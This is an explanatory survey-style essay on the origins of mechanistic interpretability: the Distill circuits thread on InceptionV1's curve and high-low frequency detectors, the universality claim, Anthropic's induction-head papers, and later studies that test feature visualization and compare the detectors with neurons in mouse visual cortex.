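# The circuits thread and induction heads as the start of mechanistic interpretability

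## What the papers claimed, and the terms needed to follow them

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside a trained neural network from its weights and activations. Much of the field goes back to two series of papers. Between March 2020 and April 2021, a group led from OpenAI published the circuits thread, a set of short articles in the online journal Distill on what the individual parts of InceptionV1, an image classifier, compute. Some of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, a new AI company, and applied the approach to language models. There they described the induction head, a small mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in a text, and argued in March 2022 that such heads might account for most of how language models use their context. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)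 credit the Distill work with laying the field's foundation and use induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

### Neurons, weights and convolutions

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b, the output is

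max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

A neuron's output is called its activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. The weights are set by a training procedure rather than by hand. The procedure adjusts them over many examples until the network's outputs are good, so a network can work well even though its makers do not know how it works.

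InceptionV1 sorts photographs into categories, about a hundred of them breeds of dog. It has around 10,000 distinct neurons, which the thread's organisers considered few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time. Most of its layers are convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the image, so a neuron that detects an edge in one corner detects it everywhere. The connection between two neurons is a grid of numbers, often five by five. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, a positive number in that cell raises the later neuron's activation and a negative number lowers it. Because the grid is laid out spatially, a person can look at it as a picture.

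Researchers can test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its output or replacing it with something uninformative and then seeing what the network does. A neuron may fire on every photograph of a dog and still contribute nothing to the answer "dog". Ablation can reveal this lack of effect, which correlation alone can't show. Barez and colleagues make this kind of intervention one of their two criteria for calling an analysis mechanistic.

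### Tokens, attention heads and the residual stream

Modern language models are transformers, which receive text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the architecture in a way that makes it easier to analyze. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which begins the residual stream at that position. Each layer then reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of the earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

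A transformer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. Its other layers are attention layers, and each contains several attention heads that run in parallel. An attention head reads from the residual stream at earlier tokens and adds what it has read to the stream at the current one. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's behaviour has two independent parts: which earlier tokens it reads from, and what it copies from them. Without attention heads, a transformer could predict the next word only from the current one, for example by learning that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

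### Interpretability around 2020

When the circuits thread began, machine learning research leaned heavily towards images. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's two communities, cites a count of the papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference. Over three times as many papers referred to the main computer vision conference as to any computational linguistics conference.

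In computer vision, the dominant way to explain a network was the saliency map. If a network has labelled a photograph "dog", a saliency method scores each pixel by how much it matters to that label, usually by calculating how far the output would shift if the pixel changed slightly, and displays the scores as a heat map over the photograph. As Barez and colleagues point out, methods of this type identify the inputs that matter without explaining the computation between input and output. Researchers had also begun to distrust the maps themselves, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven sceptical papers from 2016 to 2020. Chris Olah, who led the circuits work, has said that he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods.

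People who studied language models had other tools. A probe is a small classifier that tries to predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the information is present in that layer. Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, then came under scrutiny. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that, without proper baselines, many probing methods seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the information. Attention maps, which show how strongly each token draws on the others, prompted a similar debate about how much they explain.

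Language researchers had also studied single neurons, and many had checked their findings by intervening on the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore call the circuits approach new and important within computer vision, but are much less willing to call it new for language models. Their point affects how much credit the later Anthropic papers deserve for the approach, rather than for their particular findings.

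### The three claims of *Zoom In*

The thread opened on 10 March 2020 with an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, who proposed that researchers treat single neurons, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of study. They put forward three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously and understand.
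3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. (The essay's name for this is universality.)

A "direction" is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If the layer's activations are a₁ to aₙ, a direction is a list of coefficients v₁ to vₙ, and the strength of the feature on a given image is v₁a₁ + … + vₙaₙ. When one coefficient is 1 and the others are 0, the feature is a single neuron, as in most of the essay's examples. The essay uses the more general definition because some neurons do not make sensible units. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues admitted that such polysemantic neurons were a major obstacle to their programme.

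The essay's glossary defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a single number, and by that definition every network has features. The claim open to dispute is that features are typically *meaningful*, in the sense that they respond to a property a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Many researchers doubted this in 2020. Some held that image classifiers rely mainly on texture and local patterns, and that a supposed "ear detector" might be picking up something correlated with ears. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the thread, gives this disagreement as the reason for examining one family of neurons so closely. *Zoom In* bases the word "typically" on thousands of hours of experience looking at neurons and a handful of worked examples. Readers can check the examples, but there are only a few, and they were chosen as illustrations.

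A circuit is a set of features, often fewer than a dozen, together with the weights between them. In one of the essay's examples, Olah and colleagues found two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for dog heads that face left and one for dog heads that face right. Each pathway has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later neurons take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have managed with something much cruder, such as a neuron that fires on any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They noted that more direct connections also reach the later neurons and bypass both pathways, so this account is incomplete. They planned to test it in a later article by editing the weights, but none of the nine articles that Distill lists for the thread is about dog heads.

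Editing weights makes a claim about a circuit falsifiable, because somebody who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will happen when a particular weight changes. Olah and colleagues thought this gave claims about circuits an advantage over statements about a whole network, which are hard to formulate precisely and harder to get right. They acknowledged that each established fact about a circuit is very small compared with what the model does overall. They expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break down statements about a model's behaviour into statements about its circuits, though in 2020 this was only a hope.

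They had the least evidence for universality, and called it anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features in several vision models. They did not think the whole approach depended on universality. If it holds, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on each new model. If it mostly fails, researchers would have to choose a few models that are especially important to society and hope that those models stop changing every year. Intermediate cases are also possible, where only some lessons transfer.

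In the essay, Olah and colleagues label all three of their claims "speculative" and compare them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims, that the cell is the unit of structure in living things and that it is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. His third, that cells form freely, much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong version of an idea is worth stating even if it may turn out false. The comparison is modest in allowing that one of their own claims might be wrong, but it is also rather ambitious, because it puts a web essay about one image classifier next to a founding text of cell biology.

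They added that they meant the claims both as empirical statements about networks and as advice on how to look at them. This matters for judging how the claims have held up, because even if evidence from other networks refutes the statements, the advice can still be useful as long as people who follow it keep finding things.

### From Distill to Anthropic

The rest of the thread appeared over the following thirteen months. *Curve Detectors* and a catalogue of the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers came out in 2020. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020) followed on 8 December and is about networks that learn many transformed copies of one feature, such as rotated versions. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) came out on 27 January, *Curve Circuits* (2021) on 30 January and *Visualizing Weights* (2021) on 4 February. The last two articles, *Branch Specialization*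 (2021) on 5 April and *Weight Banding* (2021) on 8 April, are about larger-scale structure rather than small circuits.

Distill presented this work as "early stage exploratory research" and used an unusual editorial process for the thread. Researchers could suggest articles in an open chat channel. The thread's existing authors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill also invited critical commentary from experts in neighbouring fields.

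By then the group was splitting up. Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, came from OpenAI, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). When Anthropic (2021) announced its first large funding round on 28 May, it listed "Circuit-Based Interpretability" among its team's earlier research. Distill had gone on hiatus, so the interpretability team set up its own website, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which lists the Distill articles as the work it builds on. But of the six people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah also co-wrote the two papers that opened the new series.

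Elhage and colleagues published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on 22 December 2021. They studied toy transformers with at most two layers, all of them attention layers. GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, had 96 layers and alternated attention with MLPs. The researchers left out MLPs partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called this omission a major weakness. They found induction heads in the two-layer models.

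On 8 March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues extended the idea to models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They hypothesized that induction heads provide the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They used "in-context learning" to mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th token and the 500th. Many other researchers use the phrase for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The two abilities tend to go together, but a result about one need not hold for the other. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

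The papers in both series hedged their main claims, but the field has since come to treat them as its starting point. Part of the explanation may be that the results persuaded readers, which depends on what was demonstrated in each case and how well the demonstration holds up. Another part depends on whether the methods still worked when researchers applied them to models far larger than InceptionV1 or a two-layer transformer. The remaining question is how much of the papers' standing comes from the community that adopted them, its vocabulary and its training materials, and would be much the same if the evidence were weaker.

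## Curve detectors and the algorithm read from their weights

The most detailed evidence in the circuits thread concerns ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each one responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Curves were a convenient test case because researchers already agreed that image classifiers detect edges, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. A computer can also draw as many curves as an experiment needs, and mixed3b is close enough to the image that a person can trace every connection back to the pixels. The group estimated that understanding the ten neurons would take a week, but spent months on them.

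### What the neurons respond to

Each curve detector fires most strongly at one orientation. Its activation falls as the curve turns away from that orientation, and a curve that bends the opposite way pushes the neuron well below its firing threshold. The ten neurons cover the full circle, but unevenly, with two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Some other neurons in the layer respond to curves in two orientations and partly fill these gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found further curve detectors in the gaps, each spread over several neurons.

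The curve detectors respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and when short lines run perpendicular to it, like the teeth of a comb. Nobody has settled why the short lines matter. Brightness and texture make little difference. The neurons are inactive most of the time, and neuron 379, which the group studied most closely, fires in about 11% of cases across ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train InceptionV1.

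Olah and colleagues use the term "curve detector" narrowly. They exclude neurons that detect circles, spirals and S-shapes, which are built from curves, and neurons that detect straight lines or sharp corners. In the next layer, one neuron seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also fired at two other angles. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so the researchers reclassified it as a detector of tilted circles. They conceded that such decisions can be subjective.

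Saying that a neuron detects curves means that curves themselves cause it to fire, rather than something that tends to appear alongside them. It also means that the neuron responds to many kinds of curves and responds weakly, if at all, to anything else. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the curve neurons do detect curves, four based on the neurons' behavior and three on their weights. They meant the list as a general toolkit, since none of the arguments depends on the feature being a curve.

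### Evidence from behaviour

Feature visualization starts with an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the group added a term that rewarded variety. Many of the photographs that excite neuron 379 most strongly show clocks, so somebody who saw only those photographs might take it for a clock detector. Feature visualization avoids this kind of false correlation, since everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. But the method finds only what excites the neuron most, so it can miss unrelated things that excite the neuron weakly.

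To check for weaker responses, the group sampled ImageNet photographs across a curve detector's full range of activation. Clean curves in the expected orientation activated it most strongly, and curves that were too flat or slightly turned activated it less. Images with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or had no arc. Without seeing the activations, Nick Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve.

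Cammarata's labels matched neuron 379's strong activations well but its weak ones less cleanly. Strong firing is so rare that most of the images a person would call curves fall in the range where the neuron fires weakly or not at all. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, so they did not publish the usual figures for how many curves the neuron detects. Instead, they weighted each level of activation by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. To support this, they visualized which earlier neurons had driven the activation, and often found a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. Their explanation may well be right, but the check is itself a form of feature visualization, so it is not independent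 of the argument above.

**Synthetic examples.** Photographs contain many things besides curves, so the group also drew its own stimuli, varying the radius, orientation, colour and background. Some simple drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. Straight lines and sharp corners raised it much less. An angle excited the neuron weakly when one arm lay along the line of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. This counts against the idea that the neuron responds to any shape that points the right way. However, barely visible changes in curvature or orientation could move the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes what the neuron usually does but fails for some small distortions. The test would also miss any second trigger that no one thought to draw.

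When the group rotated photographs that excited one curve neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation began to fire. This continued around the circle. This joint tuning shows that the ten neurons belong together, because unrelated neurons that merely responded to similar-looking images would not take over from one another in this way. It provides little evidence about whether the network has ten features here or a single feature that varies with angle, a question that came up again in 2026.

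Olah and colleagues concluded that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron has its own orientation, and that any other trigger, which they could not rule out, must be rare or weak. They thought their evidence met the standard used in neuroscience, where several of the tests come from. The behavioural evidence supports their conclusion fairly well, though it is least certain for weak activations.

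### How the weights detect a curve

The curve neurons in mixed3b receive their main input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. If aₖ(x, y) is the activation of earlier neuron k at position (x, y), and wₖ(i, j) is the weight at offset (i, j) in its five-by-five grid, the curve neuron's activation at that position is

max(0, Σₖ Σᵢⱼ wₖ(i, j) · aₖ(x + i, y + j) + b),

where b is a constant. The algorithm is in the pattern of the weights wₖ:

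1. For an early curve detector with the same orientation as the later one, the positive weights trace out the shape of the curve across the grid, with small negative weights or zeros around them. The early detector picks up a short piece of curve, and each piece that lies along the larger arc adds to the total.
2. For an early detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the same arc are negative. A curve that bends the wrong way therefore lowers the total.
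3. For an early detector turned only slightly, the weights are still positive but often larger at the end of the arc where its orientation fits better.
4. For the next curve neuron in the family, the whole arrangement is the same but rotated.

When an arc with the preferred orientation appears in the image, early detectors fire at several points along it. Their activations are multiplied by positive weights, so the sum is large. Turning the image upside down makes a different set of early detectors fire, and their weights are negative, so the output is zero. This fits the observation that curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b also respond weakly to curves turned 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, while those in mixed3b do not.

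The rotation also makes the circuit much easier to explain, because an account of one curve neuron carries over to the other nine. Olah and colleagues call this equivariance, meaning that when the feature rotates, the weights that produce it rotate too.

The **implementation argument** is that a person can find this algorithm in the weights and finds no sign of a competing one. No collection of images can cover every input, but the weights determine the response to all of them, including ones nobody has tried. However, the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights, whose effects can add up. The published grids also simplify the network slightly. In InceptionV1, the input first passes through a narrow intermediate step with its own cut-off at zero, but the grids multiply the two sets of weights together as if that cut-off were absent.

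*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) provides some support from a different network and method. Its experiments remove weights from AlexNet, an older image classifier, while preserving a chosen neuron's response to chosen images. In a neuron that detects concentric circles, the responses to corners at different angles depended on separable sets of weights, as one would expect if the network assembles a circle from detectors of arcs at different orientations. Corners could excite these arc detectors because the arms of a corner are tangent to an arc at its two ends, and the drawings of angles had produced a similar effect in InceptionV1.

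The **argument from use** is based on the later neurons that take input from the curve detectors. These neurons respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and their weights combine the curves in the expected arrangement, so the curve response is unlikely to be a by-product that the network doesn't use. But the argument depends on the later neurons being labelled correctly, and those labels come from the same methods used to label the curve detectors. It is stronger for a circle detector, which anyone can test with drawn circles, than for neurons deeper in the network.

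### The handwritten version

If the account of the algorithm is good enough, a person should be able to build working curve detectors from it. The group did this as a "clean room" exercise, setting the weights from their understanding of the circuit without copying them from InceptionV1. In his slides for the 2020 CVPR computer vision conference, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with weights filled in by a small Python program.

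The program starts with simple edge filters and combines them into rudimentary lines. It combines those into lines and early curves, then builds the final curve detectors from both. At every stage, it places positive weights along the tangent of the shape it is building and makes rotated copies. The result has around 50,000 parameters, too many for a person to sensibly choose one at a time, but a short program can generate them because so many are rotations of the same pattern.

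*Curve Circuits* compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they responded in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations. The handmade neurons handled colours and textures less well. This makes sense because the algorithm as described is about shape, and InceptionV1's early layers have additional mechanisms for handling the surfaces of real objects.

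The reconstruction is probably the most impressive of the seven arguments, because writing new weights that work is much harder than telling a plausible story about a picture of existing ones. It shows that the described algorithm is *sufficient* to detect curves, but similar activations on line drawings don't establish how much of the natural neurons' contribution to classifying photographs the algorithm accounts for. A more demanding test would replace the original neurons with the handmade ones and measure the accuracy of the whole network. In an online discussion of the essay by Olah and colleagues, one commenter raised a general version of this problem, asking how much performance somebody would lose if they reimplemented the 95% of a network that they understood and discarded the other 5%.

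### Dog heads, a harder case

Curves are simple, so the results above leave open whether the method works on complicated features. The group's main example of a complicated feature is the dog-head circuit. Neuron 409 in layer mixed4b fires on photographs of dog heads, and Olah's slides list two less interesting explanations for this. The neuron might detect snouts anywhere within a large area, or a fur texture found only on heads. Its visualization shows a snout, eyes and fur in a consistent arrangement, which Olah took as support for the idea that it detects dog heads.

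The weights along the circuit's left-facing and right-facing pathways encode position. A neuron for a right-facing head joined to a neck receives positive input from the right-facing head detector only on the right of the neck, where the head should be. Where the two pathways join, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions, so the snout is at the same point whichever way the dog faces. Olah and colleagues add that the negative weights between the pathways make the circuit behave a little like an exclusive "or", because strong evidence for both directions at once partly cancels out.

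These details are hard to explain if the network only checks for a jumble of dog parts, but they are still an interpretation of the weights. In one test of this interpretation, reported in Olah's slides, the group removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector from the circuit, and the network misclassified animals that faced right.

This is the right kind of experiment, but the slides give the result in one line with no error rates. The important comparison is with animals that face left. If the network still classified those correctly, the edit would be good evidence for separate pathways. If accuracy fell for both directions, the edit would show only that the neuron was useful, as many neurons are. Since some connections bypass the two pathways, the size of the effect would also indicate how much the network relies on the described circuit.

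The dog-head circuit therefore rests on much less evidence than the curve circuit, and the difference is typical of the project at the time. Olah estimated in the slides that the group understood 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons quite well, both figures being approximate, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The first five layers have 1,056 neurons, so the group would have understood only about a quarter of the later ones well. He also wrote that no one yet understood any non-trivial neural network.

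### Testing feature visualizations on people

Feature visualization is one of the seven arguments, and it also supplies the pictures that researchers use as names for neurons when they read a diagram of weights. In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compared these pictures to variable names in a computer program. He said they suggest what a neuron does and offer some causal evidence, but anyone who wants to be confident should investigate the neuron the way researchers investigated the curve detectors.

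Between 2020 and 2023, several experiments measured how much people learn from feature visualizations. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that strongly excited the unit, which were included as a baseline.

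*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what changes a unit's activation. Participants judged which of two patches of a photograph, if covered, would change the activation more. They scored 60% with no reference images, 68% with feature visualizations, and 66 to 67% with alternatives such as photographs from the dataset. The visualizations helped a little, but about as much as the alternatives did, which counts against the claim that they have a special advantage in revealing causes.

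In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected more than 120,000 responses about units in nine image models. None of the models was easier for people to interpret than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old, and the most recent ones seemed to be harder.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) challenged the visualization method itself in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*. They altered networks so that the visualizations showed arbitrary images unrelated to how the networks behaved on normal photographs. This effect requires tampering with the network, but they also found that ordinary networks process visualizations quite differently from photographs. A visualization may therefore show something that does make a neuron fire, but through a path in the network that photographs seldom activate.

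These results weaken feature visualization as an argument on its own, but they do little to weaken the case for curve detectors. That case also rests on the photographs at every level of activation, the drawn curves, the rotation experiment and the handwritten weights, and the higher score for photographs in the first study supports the use of dataset examples. The labels in the curve circuit are also easy to check by other means, because the circuit is only a few layers deep. The results are a bigger problem for the account of the dog-head circuit, which relies on visualizations to name most of the neurons. If some of those names are wrong, the tidy arrangement of the weights may mean something else.

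### Ten neurons or one curve

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, accept that the ten neurons respond to curves but question whether a single neuron is the right unit. They argue that the neurons are partial views of one feature, a continuous loop of curve orientations. They trained a small network to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few *blocks*, each a group of directions. A feature can then have both a strength and a position within its block. Older methods allow a feature only a strength along one direction, so they need many features to cover the loop.

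A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. When the researchers turned a drawn curve through an angle θ from 0 to 360 degrees, the block's output traced a closed loop, which they broke down into waves of increasing frequency:

m(θ) = m₀ + Σω (pω cos ωθ + qω sin ωθ),

where m₀, pω and qω are fixed vectors. The component with ω = 1 goes round once per full turn and accounts for 59% of the variation. The next two account for 18% and 12%. The second, ω = 2, takes the same value for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues think it explains why some families of curve neurons respond to both, which the original group had noticed without having an explanation.

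A formula like this can fit any loop if it has enough waves, so the meaningful result is the concentration in the first three. Fel and colleagues found that this concentration was far from what a random baseline would produce. They had also tested the method on artificial data with known answers. Blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of the variation in each feature, while a conventional sparse autoencoder, which uses single directions, recovered about 53%. That test favours blocks because the researchers built the data out of loops, spheres and similar shapes.

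Fel and colleagues describe the splitting of the curve into many features as an artifact of the analysis. This is convincing for the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, since the analyst chooses the autoencoder, but less convincing for the neurons. InceptionV1 applies its cut-off at zero to each neuron separately, and the weights to the next layer attach to individual neurons, so the ten curve detectors are real parts of the computation, however one best describes the information they carry.

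The 2020 evidence from rotation and from the weights is compatible with the newer account, which arguably makes that evidence more convincing. But the newer account weakens the assumption that each feature corresponds to one direction. It holds that a curve neuron samples the loop at one orientation, and that the neuron's weights are the common pattern rotated to that orientation.

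## High-low frequency detectors and the claim that features recur

Curve detectors were an unsurprising find in an image classifier, since neuroscientists had already found curve-sensitive cells in animals. The team had not expected the neurons in the thread's second worked example. In mixed3a, the layer just before the curve detectors, fifteen neurons respond when one side of the area they cover has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Fine detail has a high spatial frequency because its brightness changes over short distances, and smooth areas have a low one, so the group named the neurons high-low frequency detectors.

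The photographs that excite these neurons suggest that they help to find the edges of objects. Many show a sharp, textured object, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird, against a blurred background. A camera blurs whatever is out of focus, so the line between detail and blur is often the edge of an object. But the neurons also fire at the text of a watermark, where no object ends. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* therefore distinguishes them from boundary detectors, which appear in the next layer and combine several clues. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to the high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. One, which detects vertical boundaries, also takes input from neurons for edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. It responds in much the same way whichever side has the fine detail.

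### How earlier neurons produce the response

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a seem to combine neurons from the previous layer that respond to fine or smooth texture at any angle, arranging them side by side. The weights favour this explanation over the alternative, that the previous layer supplies rough versions of the detectors that already have an orientation, as it does for curves. The strongest inputs to all the detectors fall into the same two groups, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures.

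To check that the groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few components. With two components, the weight from earlier neuron k at offset (i, j) is roughly

wₖ(i, j) ≈ hₖP(i, j) + lₖQ(i, j).

The non-negative numbers hₖ and lₖ give neuron k's share in the high-frequency and low-frequency components. P and Q are the two components' grids of positive and negative weights. In the published examples, Q is close to P with the signs reversed. A detector therefore adds evidence for fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and subtracts evidence for the opposite arrangement. Evidence from a uniform texture largely cancels out. Rotating the grids gives the detector for another orientation.

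The researchers then tested the two components on drawn wave patterns. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and the angle of the waves had little effect on either. The split may look unusually clean in InceptionV1 because the connection between these two layers passes through a narrow intermediate step. One input, a neuron for texture contrast with its own spatial arrangement, doesn't quite fit. It seems to contribute mainly as another detector of fine texture.

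### Why an unexpected feature is useful evidence

A researcher who expects to find curves may see them in an ambiguous picture. The curve work ran this risk when the team went back to photographs labelled as having no curve and found faint ones. Expectation cannot explain the high-low frequency detectors in the same way, because Olah and colleagues were confused by these neurons at first and had no ready-made category for them. Once they had a description, they could test it by drawing patterns that varied the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies, and the neurons' responses could have shown it was wrong.

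This only partly answers the objection. People can invent a story for a pattern after they have seen it, and the team could choose its examples from around a thousand neurons in the early layers. The case shows that the method can find features that people had no name for, but it doesn't show how often the method fails.

### The same detectors in other networks

When Olah and colleagues proposed universality, their main evidence was that both families of detectors appeared in several image classifiers. They showed examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, a residual network, whose shortcuts let information skip layers. They had also seen such features in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal because they had not yet made a systematic comparison.

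They also said that to test the claim properly, researchers would have to establish what the feature is in each network, then find the same pattern of weights between the same features over several layers. Correlated activations are not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same photographs.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* gave partial evidence in 2021 that features recur across networks. It reports families of these detectors that cover the full circle of orientations in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The weights in AlexNet and in versions of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 also split into a high-frequency and a low-frequency component. This is evidence that the circuit recurs as well as the feature, although the circuit is only one step deep. The article offers only three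 candidate neurons for the version of AlexNet trained on scenes. The comparisons rely largely on looking at pictures, and the networks are all convolutional classifiers trained on photographs, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of models.

Distill announced *Curve Detectors* as the first of three articles on curve-detecting neurons. The second was *Curve Circuits*. The third was to examine how common these neurons are across models, but it is not on Distill's list of the thread's articles, and the group seems never to have published it. Its best-understood feature therefore seems not to have received the systematic comparison that the universality claim needed.

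### A possible match in the mouse brain

If different artificial networks learn the same features, brains might learn them too. Curve detectors are a weak test of this because researchers knew about them in animals first. Olah and colleagues wrote that discovering a feature in artificial networks and only later in biology would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate.

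The closest thing to a confirmation comes from Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, who had released an earlier version, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2023), as a preprint. They studied V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, in four steps:

1. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice and recorded the activity of thousands of neurons.
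2. They trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. Across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after a correction for noise.
3. They used this model to compute the most exciting image for each neuron, plus 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible while keeping at least 85% of the predicted response.
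4. They showed the computed images to the same neurons in the living animals.

In the animals, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than the model had predicted. These images showed that many neurons divide their receptive field, the area of the image to which they respond, into two parts. One part responds to a fixed pattern, while the other responds to any crop from a particular texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. Images built on this plan produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images that treated the whole receptive field as a single texture.

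In 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the texture part favoured higher spatial frequencies than the fixed part. To test whether this helps detect object boundaries, the researchers took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with striped patterns. According to the model, 99.1% of the neurons responded most to an image with a boundary. The two sides of the boundary differed only in frequency for 39.2% of all the neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. Most simulated cells of the classical types responded best to a single uniform pattern, so the procedure does not by itself produce a preference for boundaries.

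Ding and colleagues write that the mouse neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is real, and their method did not assume it. But they describe the study as exploratory, and they draw the parallel in their discussion without measuring how well the two kinds of neuron match. They confirmed the two-part structure in live mice but tested the response to frequency boundaries only in the model, which is itself a convolutional network. The match is also imperfect, because both sides of the detector in InceptionV1 respond to general texture, while the mouse neurons need a particular pattern on one side. The study makes it more plausible that artificial and biological vision arrive at similar features, but it is a less clear case of prediction than Olah and colleagues had in mind.

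### Features, circuits and whole representations

Discussions of universality often conflate three claims. Two networks may have similar features, such as a neuron in each that responds to commas. They may have similar circuits, meaning they compute those features from the same parts in the same way. Or their layers may have similar representations overall, so that inputs close together in one network are close together in the other.

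Any of these can hold without the others. Suppose that a is the list of activations in a layer of one network, and that the corresponding layer of a second network has activations

b = Ra,

where R is a rotation. A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so a comparison of the two layers as wholes would find them identical. Yet each neuron in the second network is a mixture of neurons from the first, and no two need match. Similar neurons do not guarantee similar circuits either, because a network could detect a car from its wheels and windows or from the road beneath it.

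Research on whole representations began before the circuits thread and has given mixed results. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. According to the literature review in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), Li and colleagues found that networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not identical basis vectors, much as in the rotation example. Some later studies found very low similarity between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Others joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple linear map and lost little performance. This suggests that the layers carry similar information, but it leaves open whether their individual neurons correspond.

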